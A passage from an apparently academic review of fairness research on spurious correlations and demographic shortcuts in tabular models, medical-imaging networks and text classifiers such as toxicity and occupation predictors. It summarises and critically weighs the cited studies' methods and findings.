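Most of these experiments trained a model from scratch. TabPFN is instead a neural network that its developers trained once, on millions of artificial tables generated from random causal rules. To make predictions for a new table, it takes labelled examples as part of its input, much as a language model takes a prompt. Its training on these artificial tables might make it better at telling causes from accidental associations.

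Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested this by adding an artificial column to four datasets. In training, its values centred on 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. In testing, they centred on −1 for positives and stayed around 0 for negatives. Accuracy on the altered test data was:

| | Heart | Bank | Law | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 87% | 97% | 21% | 75% |
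| Random forest | 68% | 94% | 56% | 77% |
| Small neural network | 54% | 93% | 23% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 49% | 90% | 19% | 74% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations, apart from an anomaly on the Law dataset. The Heart result supports this conclusion. TabPFN's accuracy fell 9 points from 96% on the unaltered data, while logistic regression's fell 35 points.

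The other results need more caution because the added column misleads a model only about positive examples. A model that relies on it will call nearly everybody negative, so its accuracy will be close to the share of negatives. In Adult, 76% of people are negative, and all four models scored within about two points of that. Their scores are therefore not evidence of robustness, and all four may have relied on the added column. The same reasoning would explain the collapse on Law if most of its examples are positive. On this evidence, TabPFN resists a planted shortcut in some small or easy datasets, but its training on causal rules doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts.

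The team also created an association by selection, as a biased survey might. They removed 70% of the women who worked long hours from training samples of Adult, supposing that these women would be less willing to report their income. The parity gap, averaged over race and sex, rose from 16 to 23 points for TabPFN and by 4 to 9 points for the other models. Similar selection in the other three datasets changed TabPFN's gap by at most a few points and did not always increase it. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead makes fairness part of the initial training. It reports smaller gaps on 120 census tasks and 12 others, with weaker results where age was the protected attribute.

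Size alone does not seem to solve the problem for models that match images with text. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 publicly available models. Larger models tended to do better on ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and performance. The correlation was 0.48 on CelebA, where one attribute is associated with the label, and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, which combines several such attributes. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to accuracy in the worst group than model size was. These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, so they can't show that better data caused the higher accuracy.

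### How closely planted associations resemble real ones

A planted association shows what a network does under given conditions, but not how often real datasets meet those conditions. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the uncertainty about the label disappears once the attribute is known, which is the mutual information divided by H(Y):

| Label and attribute | Uncertainty removed |
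|---|---|
| Adult: income and sex | 5% |
| CelebA: blond hair and sex | 14% |
| Hall and colleagues at ε = 0.3: class and inversion | 28% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup and sex | 43% |
| CIFAR-10S: which five classes, and colour | 71% |
| Li and colleagues' synthetic data | 92% |
| Extreme versions of Adult and CelebA | 100% |

The figure for makeup comes from counts in the 2023 paper, in which 66% of the women in CelebA but only 0.3% of the men wear heavy makeup. Strong associations therefore occur in real data, though this one is weaker than most of the planted ones. The largest biases come from planted associations stronger than any real one in the table.

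Li and colleagues argue that strong associations are common, especially in small medical datasets. One of their examples is a set of brain scans in which patients with HIV were 51 years old on average and people without it 45. They call age a very strong source of bias in this dataset. But ages varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 8 and 17 years. If ages were roughly normally distributed, a random patient with HIV would be older than a random person without it only about 62% of the time, so a difference in averages can make an association look stronger than it is.

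Colour and inversion also may not stand in well for sex or race. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gender is more fluid than a choice between colour and grayscale, is harder for a network to recognize, and affects an image in much more complicated ways. Hall and colleagues' blending experiment suggests that how hard an attribute is to recognize matters a great deal, so experiments with colour may overstate what happens with sex or race.

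The Adult and CelebA experiments avoid this problem by planting an association with a real attribute. But a person's sex can affect how the labelled feature looks, whereas turning a photograph of a truck gray doesn't change the truck's shape. Even when the CelebA network was trained on equal numbers from every combination of sex and hair colour, Li and colleagues found that it recognized hair colour more accurately in women, perhaps because blond hair is easier to see when it is long.

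## Evidence from medical imaging

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the association themselves and made it stronger than real ones usually are. Hospital records already contain associations, such as the higher rate of many diseases in older patients, and it isn't obvious which of them a network has learned. Several teams have shown that networks can recognize a patient's race, sex or age from a scan, but it is much harder to show that a network's diagnosis depends on that information.

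### What networks can read from a scan

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images. Networks also recognize age and sex, which is less surprising because both visibly affect the body.

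The team tested whether simpler features could explain how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached 0.65, still far below the networks. The signal was also not confined to one part of the image. A ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole, and the networks predicted race better than chance even from images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

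Gichoya and colleagues argued that differences in how hospitals take images could not explain this. Their networks also worked on scans from other hospitals, and in two of the datasets all patients had presumably gone through the same procedures in the same places.

Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) weakens that argument. It traced part of the signal about race to technical settings, and reported that correcting for them reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which models wrongly call some groups healthy more often than others. One of these settings is the view. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which gives a different view from an X-ray of a standing patient. If patients of one race get bedside X-rays more often, the view carries information about race.

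Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether models can identify race from an X-ray's shades of grey alone. They used counts of how many pixels had each shade, which discard all shapes and positions, and models could still identify race. This result is consistent with models detecting differences in exposure or image processing, but doesn't prove it, because a patient's body also affects the shades.

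The demographic information that networks can extract may also vary by type of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well to the other institution. The researchers concluded that the networks had mostly inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

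If the signal comes partly from the way hospitals take images, preparing the images differently might remove some of it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. They then tested how well a classifier could predict race from the networks' internal features:

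| Preparation of images | Race AUROC, Boston | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masking everything outside the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced racial encoding on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. However, the average difference between racial groups in diagnostic AUROC fell only slightly on CheXpert, from 0.078 to 0.068, and rose slightly on the Boston images, from 0.033 to 0.035.

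Race was much harder to predict from these features than from the images in the 2022 study. A network trained to diagnose disease may discard most of the information about race that a network trained to recognize race keeps.

### Why encoding does not prove use

Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe. They train a network to diagnose a disease, freeze it, and then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the attribute from the network's internal features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about the attribute, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. Suppose a network has only two features, one that measures fluid around the lungs and one that reveals the patient's sex. If the diagnosis depends only on the fluid, a probe can predict sex perfectly, but changing the sex feature would not change any diagnosis.

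Probe results are easier to interpret when compared with those from a network that has never learned to diagnose anything. Glocker and colleagues made this comparison in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and in later work on larger models. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, networks trained on a single disease encoded race about as well as a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Learning to diagnose had therefore added little racial information, which suggests that racial shortcuts were minor or absent. The colour experiment with CIFAR-10 is a similar reason for caution when interpreting probes.

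A probe's failure to detect an attribute is also inconclusive. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) applied three kinds of probe to six models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. For one model, a linear probe predicted race no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.45), but a small neural network reached 0.70 on the same features. A diagnosis can't depend on an attribute that is absent from the model's features, but a simple probe's failure doesn't show that the attribute is absent.

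### Changing the encoding to see what follows

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, changed how strongly networks encoded an attribute and checked whether unfairness changed with it. For age, the test works as follows:

1. Build a network in which two output layers, or heads, share the same features. One head predicts the disease and the other predicts the patient's age.
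2. Multiply the age head's gradient by a chosen number before it reaches the shared features. A positive number makes the features more informative about age, a negative number makes them less so, and zero gives ordinary training.
3. Freeze the features and train a new linear model to predict age from them. Its average error in years measures the encoding, with a larger error meaning weaker encoding.
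4. Measure how much the true and false positive rates of the diagnosis change with age.
5. Repeat this for 25 multipliers and five random starts, and calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the 125 models.

If models use age as a shortcut, those that encode age more strongly should be less fair. Changing an incidental encoding should have no systematic effect on fairness.

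Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model can use it legitimately. Brown and colleagues therefore count an attribute's effect on a model as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

To measure fairness, they fitted one curve to the true positive rate and another to the false positive rate as functions of age, then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes. A slope of s multiplies the odds by e^(10s) over ten years, which they report as a percentage difference in performance per decade.

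The first experiment used models that detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Models trained in the ordinary way encoded age only weakly. The linear model's age estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age.

In the original data, patients with effusion were 3.1 years older on average than patients without it. To strengthen the association between age and effusion, the researchers removed some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. They also made a balanced version in which the two groups had similar ages.

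| Training data | Average age difference | Correlation between age error and unfairness | Disparity per decade at similar encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 (p = 0.016) | |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 (p < 0.001) | 47% |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) | 1.6% |

The correlations for the original and biased data are negative because models with a larger age error, and hence weaker encoding of age, were fairer. A shortcut would produce this pattern.

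The strongest evidence is in the last column, which compares models that encoded age about equally well, with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Those trained on biased data were still far less fair than those trained on balanced data. The association in the training data determined whether the encoding did any harm, so an auditor who measured only the encoding would have missed this difference.

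The planted association between age and effusion was also more realistic than the extreme ones in Adult and CelebA. If ages were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient with effusion would be older than a randomly chosen patient without it about 68% of the time in the biased data, compared with 55% in the original data.

The 47% is a change in odds, so the change in detection rate is smaller. If a model detected 80% of effusions at one age, 47% higher odds would mean detecting 85% at an age ten years older. The lack of correlation in the balanced data also needs careful interpretation, because the models there had almost no unfairness that stronger or weaker encoding could change.

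Averaging the sizes of the slopes also hides their direction, so two different patterns can get the same score. If the true and false positive rates both rise with age, older patients get more positive diagnoses, which is Type II bias. If the true positive rate falls while the false positive rate rises, the model makes more mistakes with older patients. Brown and colleagues found similar results for effusion with other fairness measures, so the main finding does not depend on this score alone.

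#### Race and heart size

The team next tested whether models used race as a shortcut for detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert patients who identified as Black or White. Here they measured how strongly each model encoded race by AUROC, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut. Across 123 models, the correlation was 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some models were fairer than the ordinary ones and just as accurate, so the racial information made the ordinary models less fair without improving diagnosis.

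Makar and D'Amour created the link between sex and pneumonia themselves in their CheXpert experiment. The cardiomegaly test is closer to practice because it did not need an artificial link. However, it only detects whether a shortcut is present, not how many patients get a different diagnosis because of it.

#### Acne and age

A network that recognizes skin conditions showed the warning signs of using age as a shortcut for acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions. The network encoded age strongly, and predicting age from this encoding gave an error of 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for guessing the mean. It was much less likely to recognize acne in older patients. Its fairness slope was between 0.058 and 0.076, worse than the 0.038 of the effusion models trained on biased data.

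Yet changing the age encoding had no statistically significant effect on fairness (a correlation of −0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the unfairness. The result shows that an association, strong encoding and unfairness together do not prove a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that no shortcut existed. The correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and random variation between models could easily explain the difference.

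#### Distorting the images

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to encode race, age and sex less strongly without using any information about patients' demographics. They did this by rotating, shearing, shrinking and warping the training images. On chest X-rays, the differences in error rate fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The reductions were larger for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, at 53% for age and 31% for sex, but that dataset had only 272 people.

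These results agree with those of Brown and colleagues but are less specific. Distortion changes everything a network can learn from an image, so the smaller disparities might not be due to weaker demographic encoding.

### Thousands of models, and other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared encoding and unfairness on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four diagnostic labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts.

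They measured how often each network missed disease in different groups. For most labels, this is the false negative rate. For the label "No Finding", which means a healthy X-ray, it is the false positive rate, because a false positive there is a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy. With ordinary training, the gap in this rate between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was as large as 30 percentage points.

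Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (air around a lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are high, but each is based on fewer networks than the total suggests. The published p-values imply about 24 to 34 data points per correlation.

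The correlations also can't show that encoding caused the gaps. The networks differed in their training methods and settings, which affect much more than encoding. For example, a poorly trained network might encode little about age and also make predictions so uninformative that its errors hardly vary between groups. Yang and colleagues excluded the least accurate networks, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it.

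Brown and colleagues also calculated correlations across models, but they created the differences in encoding themselves and changed the association separately. Their evidence for a causal link is therefore stronger, though it comes from far fewer models. The two studies support each other best for age, where both found that networks that encoded it more strongly made less fair predictions.

#### Fairness at home and elsewhere

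Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on five other collections of chest X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was much less consistent. For 16 combinations of label and attribute, they correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. Five correlations were negative, meaning that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and three more were positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.50, for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, to 0.98, for effusion and age. Only one of the outside collections, CheXpert, recorded race, so the results for race depend on it.

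A change in the association that a shortcut relies on would not by itself produce the negative correlations. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a fixed classifier keeps the same error rates in each group if only the groups' disease rates change, so a network's gap in Boston would carry over exactly. The negative correlations must come from something else, such as differences in how the images look or how hospitals label them. Yang and colleagues also chose a new cutoff for each dataset, which can change the gaps by itself.

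One network, trained on CheXpert to recognize healthy X-rays, wrongly called sick patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men on CheXpert images. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Developers usually have no data from the hospitals that will later use their model, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a fair model using only the developer's own data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, choosing the network with the least demographic encoding gave smaller fairness gaps on data from other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the developer's data. This is practical evidence for preferring networks that encode less demographic information. It doesn't prove that the other networks used demographics, because a network that encodes less about patients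 may also have learned fewer features specific to the Boston images.

### Foundation models

More recent studies examine foundation models instead of networks built for one task. Developers train these large networks once on many images, often with accompanying text, and others reuse them for new tasks. Users often freeze the model and train only a small classifier on its features, so whatever the model encodes is available for every later task.

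*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one such model with board-certified radiologists. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these gaps were larger than the radiologists'. The model also encoded more demographic information than the radiologists could recognize, but the comparison does not show what caused the model's gaps.

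The six models that Sourget and colleagues tested also encoded sex, age and race. Their performance varied mainly with age, with smaller differences between the sexes and most racial groups. The team found clearer signs of a shortcut unrelated to demographics. Five of the six models recognized pneumothorax better in patients who had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube is of little use for untreated patients.

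#### Association matters more than encoding

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately for 24 patient characteristics, including age, sex, race and 20 other diseases. They used 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. To measure use, they removed from a model's features everything that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, retrained the diagnostic classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell. The table shows averages over six foundation models and ten findings:

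| Characteristic | Encoding (AUROC) | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Of sex, age and heart failure, the models encoded sex most strongly, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to predict from the features, but removing it had a much larger effect. Age was strongly encoded, and removing it had a fairly large effect of 0.012.

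The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding explained 51% of the variation in these effects, and encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point. The theory of Type II bias predicts this, since an attribute unrelated to the label does not help a network predict it. But using a characteristic in this sense is not necessarily a shortcut. Heart failure, for example, changes the heart and lungs, so removing it from the features also removes real signs of disease.

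Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together. Overall AUROC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between the sexes and between age groups did not shrink on average. Removing race narrowed the gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. They conclude that the gaps mostly have other causes, such as differences between groups in the features of disease.

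This conclusion is limited, particularly for Type II bias, because it rests on differences in AUROC between groups. A group's AUROC depends only on how the model ranks members of that group against each other. If a model uses an attribute by adding the same amount to every score in a group, that ranking doesn't change. In the lending example, the AUROC is 0.92 within each group whether or not the rule uses the group, yet using it means approving 95.5% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and only 62.1% in the other. Comparing AUROCs between groups can't detect this kind of bias, so it can't show that removing the attribute failed to help.

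A small fall in overall AUROC can also hide a larger difference in errors between groups. Suppose that 56% of the lender's group 1 and 44% of group 0 would repay, a much weaker association than before. Using the group would then add only 0.0015 to the overall AUROC, as much as race added in Kim and colleagues' models, but the lender would approve 87% of the creditworthy applicants in group 1 and 81% in group 0. X-ray models are not built like this lender, but the example shows why an attribute that hardly changes AUROC may still have a larger effect on patients.

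#### Erasing demographic information

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, measured errors at fixed cutoffs. They trained small neural networks on the frozen features of two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, to diagnose patients in the CheXpert dataset. They then erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could read from the features, and retrained the networks.

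They measured underdiagnosis as the share of sick patients whom a network called healthy. Each figure below is a group's rate minus the rate for patients aged 60 to 80, in percentage points:

| Patients | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

Erasure removed about two thirds of the gap for the youngest patients with BiomedCLIP and about a quarter with RAD-DINO. It lowered test AUROC by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

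The pattern looks like the removal of an age shortcut. If older patients are more often sick, a network that uses age will call too many sick young patients healthy, so erasing age should help the young and hurt the old. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points less underdiagnosis than the 60-to-80 group to 3.5 points more. Erasure also removed more age information from BiomedCLIP than from RAD-DINO. The AUROC for recognizing age with a small neural network fell from 0.82 to 0.56 for BiomedCLIP and from 0.85 to 0.69 for RAD-DINO. The gap also shrank more in BiomedCLIP, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

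The evidence for race was weaker. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only slightly, from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

Like Brown and colleagues' test, this experiment is an intervention on the features, so it is better evidence than a correlation between encoding and gaps. But it erased all three attributes at once, along with any signs of disease that a linear model could not separate from them. The results come from three random starts on one dataset. Age gaps followed a different pattern in the NIH X-rays that the researchers also examined, so the finding may not apply to other hospitals. The erasure was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still recognize sex from RAD-DINO's features almost perfectly afterward.

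### Other explanations for the gaps

A gap in error rates can also come from the labels. For MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. Kim and colleagues note that its accuracy varied by finding, with F1 scores (a measure that penalizes both missed findings and false ones) from 0.70 to 0.95. If the program or the radiologists miss more disease in one group, a network that can recognize the group may learn a different standard for that group, as Jones and Glocker's mislabelling experiment showed. The network's predictions then depend on the attribute because of errors in the labels. Wrong labels in the test data can also produce a false gap or hide a real one.

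Disease can also look different in different groups. Brown and colleagues give the example of hereditary hair loss, which follows different patterns in men and women. Severity can differ too. If younger patients tended to have less fluid around their lungs when doctors diagnosed an effusion, a network would miss more of their effusions even if all information about age were erased from it.

Small groups cause problems in training as well as in testing, where they make the estimates noisy. Sourget and colleagues found unusually high or low results for Asian patients and for patients aged 18 to 25, and suggested that too few positive cases may be the reason. Noise also inflates any gap defined as the difference between the best and worst groups. If four groups had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the best and worst estimates would differ by about 0.06 on average.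 Kim and colleagues measured the gap between four racial groups this way and found an average of 0.069. When they averaged each group's AUROC over models and findings, the four groups were within 0.015 of each other.

A network has few training examples from small groups. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added artificial images to the training data to address this shortage. For chest X-rays, the gap in AUROC between the sexes shrank by 45% on data from another institution, and the gap between racial groups shrank by 32% on CheXpert. The program that produced these X-rays received only the diagnosis, so it probably reproduced the existing association between sex and disease. The improvement therefore suggests that a lack of varied examples had caused part of the gap. For skin images, the team also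 specified the patient's sex to make the sexes equally common within each condition. That reduces both the association and the shortage, so an improvement there could come from either change or both.

Finally, a performance gap between groups defined by one attribute may be caused by another attribute. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models more often labelled sick patients healthy if they were Black, an error that can leave patients untreated. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports that the performance of Glocker and colleagues' models in detecting effusion was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. But Sutariya and Petersen report that such racial gaps tend to disappear after researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease.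 If the Black patients in a dataset are younger on average, a network that underdiagnoses young people will underdiagnose Black patients more often even if it never uses race, and removing race from its features would not close the gap.

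## Evidence from text classifiers and systems in use

Text allows a more direct test of whether a model uses a protected attribute than medical images do. A researcher can change "he" to "she" in a document and nothing else. If the prediction changes, the model must have used the word. Some of the training data are also public, and their associations come from how people write, not from an experimenter's choices.

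### Identity terms in toxic comments

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. The team listed 51 words for identities and checked how often they appeared:

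| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the team's held-out sample. By this estimate, knowing whether a comment contains "gay" removes only about 1% of the uncertainty about toxicity across the dataset, whereas knowing a person's sex in Adult removes 5% of the uncertainty about income. The figure for "gay" is low because 99.5% of comments don't contain the word, although most of those that do are toxic. An association can therefore look negligible in a whole dataset and still be strong for the few examples it affects.

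The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". To measure this, Dixon and colleagues put each identity term into the same set of sentence templates, half of them toxic and half harmless. This produced 77,000 test sentences in which identity and toxicity were independent.

They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing passages with the overrepresented terms until each term was about as often toxic as the average comment. By the published frequencies, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 of them. As a control, they added the same number of random passages instead. They trained ten networks on each version:

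| Training data | Spread of false positive rates | Spread of false negative rates | AUROC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| With harmless uses of identity terms | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

The spread is the sum of the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, ignoring sign. With 51 terms, the sum for one network can't exceed 51, so the figures presumably cover all ten networks. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 14.5 percentage points on average before the change and 10.4 points after it.

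The control rules out the extra text as the cause, so this is good evidence that the association produced part of the bias. Most of the spread remained, however, possibly because articles read differently from comments. The networks may have learned that identity terms are harmless in encyclopedic prose but not in an argument. The experiment also tested only the identities mentioned in comments. It doesn't show how the networks treated comments by gay or Muslim people, because the researchers didn't know the identities of the people who wrote the comments.

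Newer language models have the same weakness. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two widely used models, BERT and RoBERTa, on about 269,000 comments from CivilComments, a larger collection of online comments annotated for eight identities. BERT classified 92.6% of all test comments correctly, but only 59.0% of those in its worst combination of identity and label. RoBERTa, which had more extensive initial training, had an even lower accuracy in its worst group, at 55.7%.

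Researchers have also tried to generate the missing counterexamples. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) adjusted a generative model to produce data as if label and attribute were independent. They report that classifiers trained with this data had smaller differences in false positive rates on toxicity data.

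### Which shortcuts a text classifier uses

Low accuracy in one group doesn't prove that a classifier uses identity terms, since some groups' comments may simply be harder to judge. Ravuru and Srivastava built an automated test that looks for shortcuts and then checks whether a model depends on them:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check any text for the pattern.
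2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and a second model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the classifier was using the pattern.

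They first applied the test to a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with a label, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. By this test, neither model used the pattern with the strongest association, in which "always" or a similar word appears in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second. A strong association between a pattern and a label in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the pattern.

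In CivilComments, seven of the ten patterns concerned identity, such as mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points on average. The test found terms for six of the eight annotated identities without using the annotations, missing only "male" and "female".

These effects are upper limits. The rewriting removed all of a comment's patterns together, so part of the effect credited to a religious term may have come from an insult beside it. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a reliable effect on BERT, including all seven that concerned identity. It is also hard to remove an identity from a comment without changing how toxic it is, since a comment attacking Muslims no longer attacks them once the word is removed.

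The test shows which features a model uses, but a person still has to decide which are shortcuts and which are legitimate. Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, 67 points, but they are a good reason to call a comment toxic.

In film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "excellent" were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect. The rewriting had to preserve the opinion, so it presumably replaced one negative word with another. The result suggests that rewriting a text does not by itself change the predictions much.

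### Predicting occupations from biographies

Recruiters search the web for people in particular occupations, and software can do this for them. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The first sentence of each biography stated the person's occupation, and they trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

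The study compared three classifiers: one based on which words appear, one based on averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and a recurrent neural network. For each occupation, it subtracted the true positive rate for men from the rate for women. This difference tended to be higher in occupations with a larger share of women, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86.

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-based classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it identified. If a second classifier with the same rates were applied to that group, the share would fall to about 9%.

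Bayes' theorem predicts this pattern. Suppose a biography fits "surgeon" as well as it fits another, equally common occupation in which half the people are women. If the person is a man, the odds are 0.854/0.5, or about 1.7 to 1, in favour of surgeon. If the person is a woman, they are 0.146/0.5, or about 3.4 to 1 against. A classifier that uses gender as evidence will therefore miss more women in occupations where women are rare.

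A shortage of examples could produce the same correlation, because occupations with a small share of women also tend to provide few women's biographies to learn from. The two explanations could be separated by discarding men's biographies until each occupation had equal shares of men and women, while keeping the number of women's biographies the same. If the gap shrank, the association between gender and occupation would be the more likely cause.

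To test whether gender words affected the predictions, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, and ran the classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-based classifier, 12.2% with the embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. Some changes may have come from the missing names, but others followed stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the word-based classifier identified correctly only after the swap, 14.7% had originally been labelled as models.

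#### After removing the gender words

The team then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from all the biographies and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlation between the gaps and the share of women was still 0.71 to 0.74.

Even without pronouns, the text still contained information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, a neural network predicted the person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" contributed most to its predictions. Removing the pronouns also led the occupation network to give more weight to "women", which suggests that the word had become a substitute for the pronouns.

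Such substitutes may not explain all of the remaining gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialize in different parts of an occupation. A classifier that made no use of gender could still miss more female surgeons if their work resembled that of typical surgeons less closely.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), language models fine-tuned on these biographies predicted "surgeon" and some other male-dominated professions less often for biographies with "she" and "her". *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine language models on 620 résumés whose contents gave clues to the applicant's background. Even with identifying fields removed and the listed languages held constant, the background could be recovered at a rate of 0.757. This shows that the background was encoded, though not that the models used it, and gives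 reason to doubt that deleting names makes screening blind.

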